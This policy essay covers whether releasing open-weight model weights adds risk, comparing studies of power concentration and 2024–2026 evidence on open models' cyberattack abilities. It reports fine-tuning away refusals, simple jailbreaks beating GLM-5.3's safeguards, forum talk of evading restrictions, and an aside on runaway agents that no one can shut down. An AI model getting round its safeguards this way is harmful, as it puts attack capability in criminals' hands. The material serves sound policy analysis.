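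The best reply is to ask what open weights change, as Kapoor and colleagues do about misuse. Customers of closed models depend on the model's developer, and often indirectly on the same cloud companies, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made deals with those companies. With open weights, customers can at least change their computing supplier and keep the model. Hugging Face's *AI's Never Just One Thing* adds that most approaches to AI development need less computing than the largest companies suggest. Hugging Face has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for specialised products. It is less helpful to someone who wants a general-purpose agent as capable as a platform's.

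Governments could also try to spread power without anyone publishing the most capable weights. Seger and colleagues proposed public participation in decisions about AI and special access for researchers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar discuss bans on manipulative practices, platform audits, stronger privacy law and antitrust action, and accept that some alternatives could work even without agent advocates. A public institution could run a capable model on shared computers for researchers and small companies. By Lazar's standard, this might be better than open release because, unlike a business with a downloaded copy, an institution that answers to voters has a claim to set a model's rules.

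Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, however, thought it highly unlikely that the United States would pass a law comparable to the EU's AI Act, and noted that the country had no record of successful major antitrust action against platform companies. Lazar also argues that regulating a company does not settle whether it has the right to govern its users, many of whom live in countries that had no say in the regulation. People who use a public model on a government's computers depend on that government, which is a risk if it turns authoritarian. A copy of the weights would protect them from losing access, provided they could afford to run it.

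That protection may not require the best model. An older or smaller one could compare prices or filter a news feed quite well, but it might do badly when negotiating with a platform's stronger agent. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal capability, but this would help only if platforms agreed to use weaker agents. The case for releasing the weights of the most capable models therefore depends on how much users lose by having a somewhat weaker agent.

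## 2024 to 2026: adoption, objections and new evidence on cyberattacks

Marginal risk soon became part of US policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Department of Commerce agency, had asked for comments in February 2024, and in July it published the report that the executive order had called for. NTIA assessed open-weight models by the risks and benefits they add to those of closed models and other existing technology, whereas the 2024 framework covers only the added risks. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it did not rule out future ones, and it advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

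In January 2025 about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report* for governments. They found high-level agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. Governments still had to decide what to compare a release with and how much added risk was too much.

### OpenAI's study of its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, after studying how much risk the release would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the weights, because the attacker can retrain the model. The OpenAI team therefore trained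 versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

They compared these versions with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity and on three of the team's own four biology tests, and one point better on the fourth. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by very little. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

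Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

In this study, unlike most of those that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI stated its baselines and measured against them. But it did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. It also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what attackers might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards stop most attackers, gpt-oss adds more to attackers' abilities than the comparison with o3 suggests. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and the tests measured the models' abilities, not whether a person with a model's help could do harm.

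### Objections from those who favour restriction

When developers compare a new model with those already available, each release can become the baseline for the next. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten models come out one after another and each raises the risk of some harm by 5%. A government that tolerates increases of up to 10% per release would approve all ten. The risk would then be about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although nobody had decided to accept so large a rise. Supporters of restriction can point to gpt-oss as one such step, since part of the case for releasing it was that similar models were already out.

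Kapoor and colleagues' framework provides part of the answer, because analysts can choose any baseline as long as they state it. An analyst worried about accumulation can compare every later release with the models of early 2024, which makes the whole 63% visible. The framework also has analysts consider how defences might improve, which the sum above leaves out.

Others reply that withholding one model achieves little once people can download something similar. In June 2026, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in the security newsletter Risky Business, made this argument about Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. The argument is strong for a single developer, whose restraint would prevent only the last 5%. A government rule covering every developer could prevent much more, but only if the government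 can enforce it on them, and several of the leading developers are in China.

Another objection concerns the burden of proof. A developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by publishing it later, but cannot take back a model once it is published. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted developers of highly capable models to withhold the weights at least initially. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights of dangerous models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If so, it seems reasonable to ask developers for evidence of safety before release, rather than critics for evidence of harm afterwards.

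Kapoor and colleagues accept that release is irreversible but want governments to justify any rule that would damage open development, which puts more of the burden of proof on those who favour restriction. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, has since argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not only through a few companies with closed models. Delaying release can also do permanent harm if a volunteer who maintains a widely used program lacks the tool that would have found its worst flaw.

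OpenAI's study shows that a developer can produce relevant evidence before release, but also how demanding that could be. A university or small company that had to run a similar study might have to abandon its release, so a fair rule would probably require one only from developers of the most capable models.

Seger's and Gopal's teams were mainly worried about models that did not yet exist. A framework that starts with a known misuse vector can miss abilities nobody has thought to test, and a model's abilities can grow after its release. Z.ai's experience in August 2026 supports the second concern. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, and every improvement came from further training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Someone who had assessed GLM-5.2 only as released would have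 badly underestimated what a well-equipped team could make of it two months later.

Z.ai wrote that the cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The capability can't have been a complete surprise, though, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

The 2024 paper's answer is a warning that low marginal risk may not last. Developers can repeat the assessment before every release and, like OpenAI, include what further training might add. This would catch some problems before release but would not help with weights already published.

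The paper does not address loss of control, except to set it aside in a footnote. Lazar and Dubber came closer to the subject in 2025, when they described military agents that might spread across networks beyond anyone's control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that keeping powerful AI in few hands creates single points of failure, and that governments should instead make society more resilient. Stronger defences would help against a runaway agent as well as a criminal. But if they failed, the developer of a closed model could at least shut down its own service, while nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

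### What open-weight models can now do

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not shift dramatically. They had tested models on a short piece of code, whereas by 2026 testers were giving models whole networks to attack.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks covering separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven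 months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

The network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this part of the evidence weaker because the tests included fewer networks than short tasks. Still, the tests show that such attempts have become cheap. A long run on the network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

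The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to those of a closed model from February. It added in its full report that the strongest closed American models were still significantly more capable.

GLM-5.3 was a larger step. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI to place it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That doesn't mean the gap had widened since July, because AISI had used different tests and had not yet tested GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported an experiment by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. No openly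 available model had done better in Irregular's tests.

Software developers sometimes publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In another Epoch AI experiment, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had counted defenders' ability to patch their software as an advantage. Patching remains an advantage only if the patch reaches users before an attacker exploits it.

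Their first assumption has held up better. Defenders with access to the best closed models have more capable tools than anyone relying on open weights. But the developers choose who gets that access, and estimates from AISI and Epoch AI suggest the advantage lasts months rather than years.

### How much risk open weights add

A six-month lag measures how long ago a closed model could do the same things, not whether attackers could use it to do them. If the closed model's developer blocked attackers from using those capabilities, an open-weight model may still give them something new.

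In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete, working cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit too.

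This is better evidence of marginal risk than a capability score, because it compares what an attacker could get from an open-weight model and from a guarded closed one. It also casts doubt on OpenAI's use of an unguarded o3 as a baseline, at least given the safeguards of 2026. However, Anthropic sells access to closed models and compared GLM-5.3's safeguards with those of its own products. Attackers who can't get past Claude's safeguards might be able to get past those of another company's model.

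Earlier open-weight models raise the baseline against which GLM-5.3 should be compared. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI. Attackers therefore already had a capable and compliant model, and GLM-5.3 added only its improvement over GLM-5.2, though that improvement was large for exploiting flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also noted that researchers could already find many of the bugs Mythos was finding without using such models. GLM-5.3 probably adds more for less skilled people, but none of these tests measured how much more damage they could do.

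There is much less evidence of what criminals have done with these models. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's restrictions, which is evidence of interest but not of damage. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He thought that even if Mythos had been accidentally released in April, it would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster.

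A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people began calling "Black October", followed within weeks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive period of repair ahead. Lambert pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox attack was only one stage of a real crime, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

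Black October is poor evidence against open weights, because a run of newly disclosed flaws doesn't show that attackers used open-weight models to find or exploit them. Closed models such as Mythos Preview were also finding many serious flaws, which would have put pressure on defenders even if nobody had released GLM-5.3.

However, the absence of a known catastrophe is only mildly reassuring. A company running a closed model can search its records for attackers and publish what it finds. Nobody has such records for a model on a criminal's own computer, so investigators may never learn which model, if any, was used in a break-in. This weak monitoring attracts criminals to open weights and also makes it hard to measure the marginal risk of releasing them.

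The 2024 conclusion is therefore out of date, though no one has shown how large the marginal risk now is. Open-weight models can do much of the work that Kapoor and colleagues had no evidence attackers were automating, with few effective safeguards. Some added risk is likely, especially from attackers who could not otherwise get such help.

### US policy in late 2026

By October 2026 the US dispute had widened to whether the most capable models should be open at all. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted more American open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured caution, according to a Newsroom America report that month. Both companies had money at stake. Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 case for restriction and was now at the Tony Blair Institute, said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,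 had warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A US ban on releasing such weights would not remove GLM-5.3 from circulation. Z.ai published it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and people outside the country would keep their copies whatever Congress decided. A ban could stop American developers from adding to the risk, and would matter more if their next open models were likely to surpass the Chinese ones. It would also make anyone who wanted an open-weight model more dependent on Chinese developers.

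Tiered release is a less drastic option that gives defenders a model before everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai used a temporary version, giving vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, when it had far less reason to worry. Two weeks may be enough to find many flaws, but it is a short time to fix them and get the fixes to users. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that getting fixes to users matters most, so the length of a useful delay would depend on how quickly updates reach people's computers.

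The US government could also restrict the use of Chinese models at home, for example by keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Businesses would have reason to resist because they can run open models locally, retrain them and usually pay less for them, as Newsroom America noted. The longer a company builds its products around one model, the harder that model may be to replace.

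Such a rule might protect a government contractor from a model with hidden faults, but it would not make GLM-5.3 less useful to a criminal. It would do more to limit dependence on Chinese developers, one of the worries behind Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's call for public models. A company that holds a model's weights can keep using its copy whatever the developer does, but it still needs someone to supply the next model.
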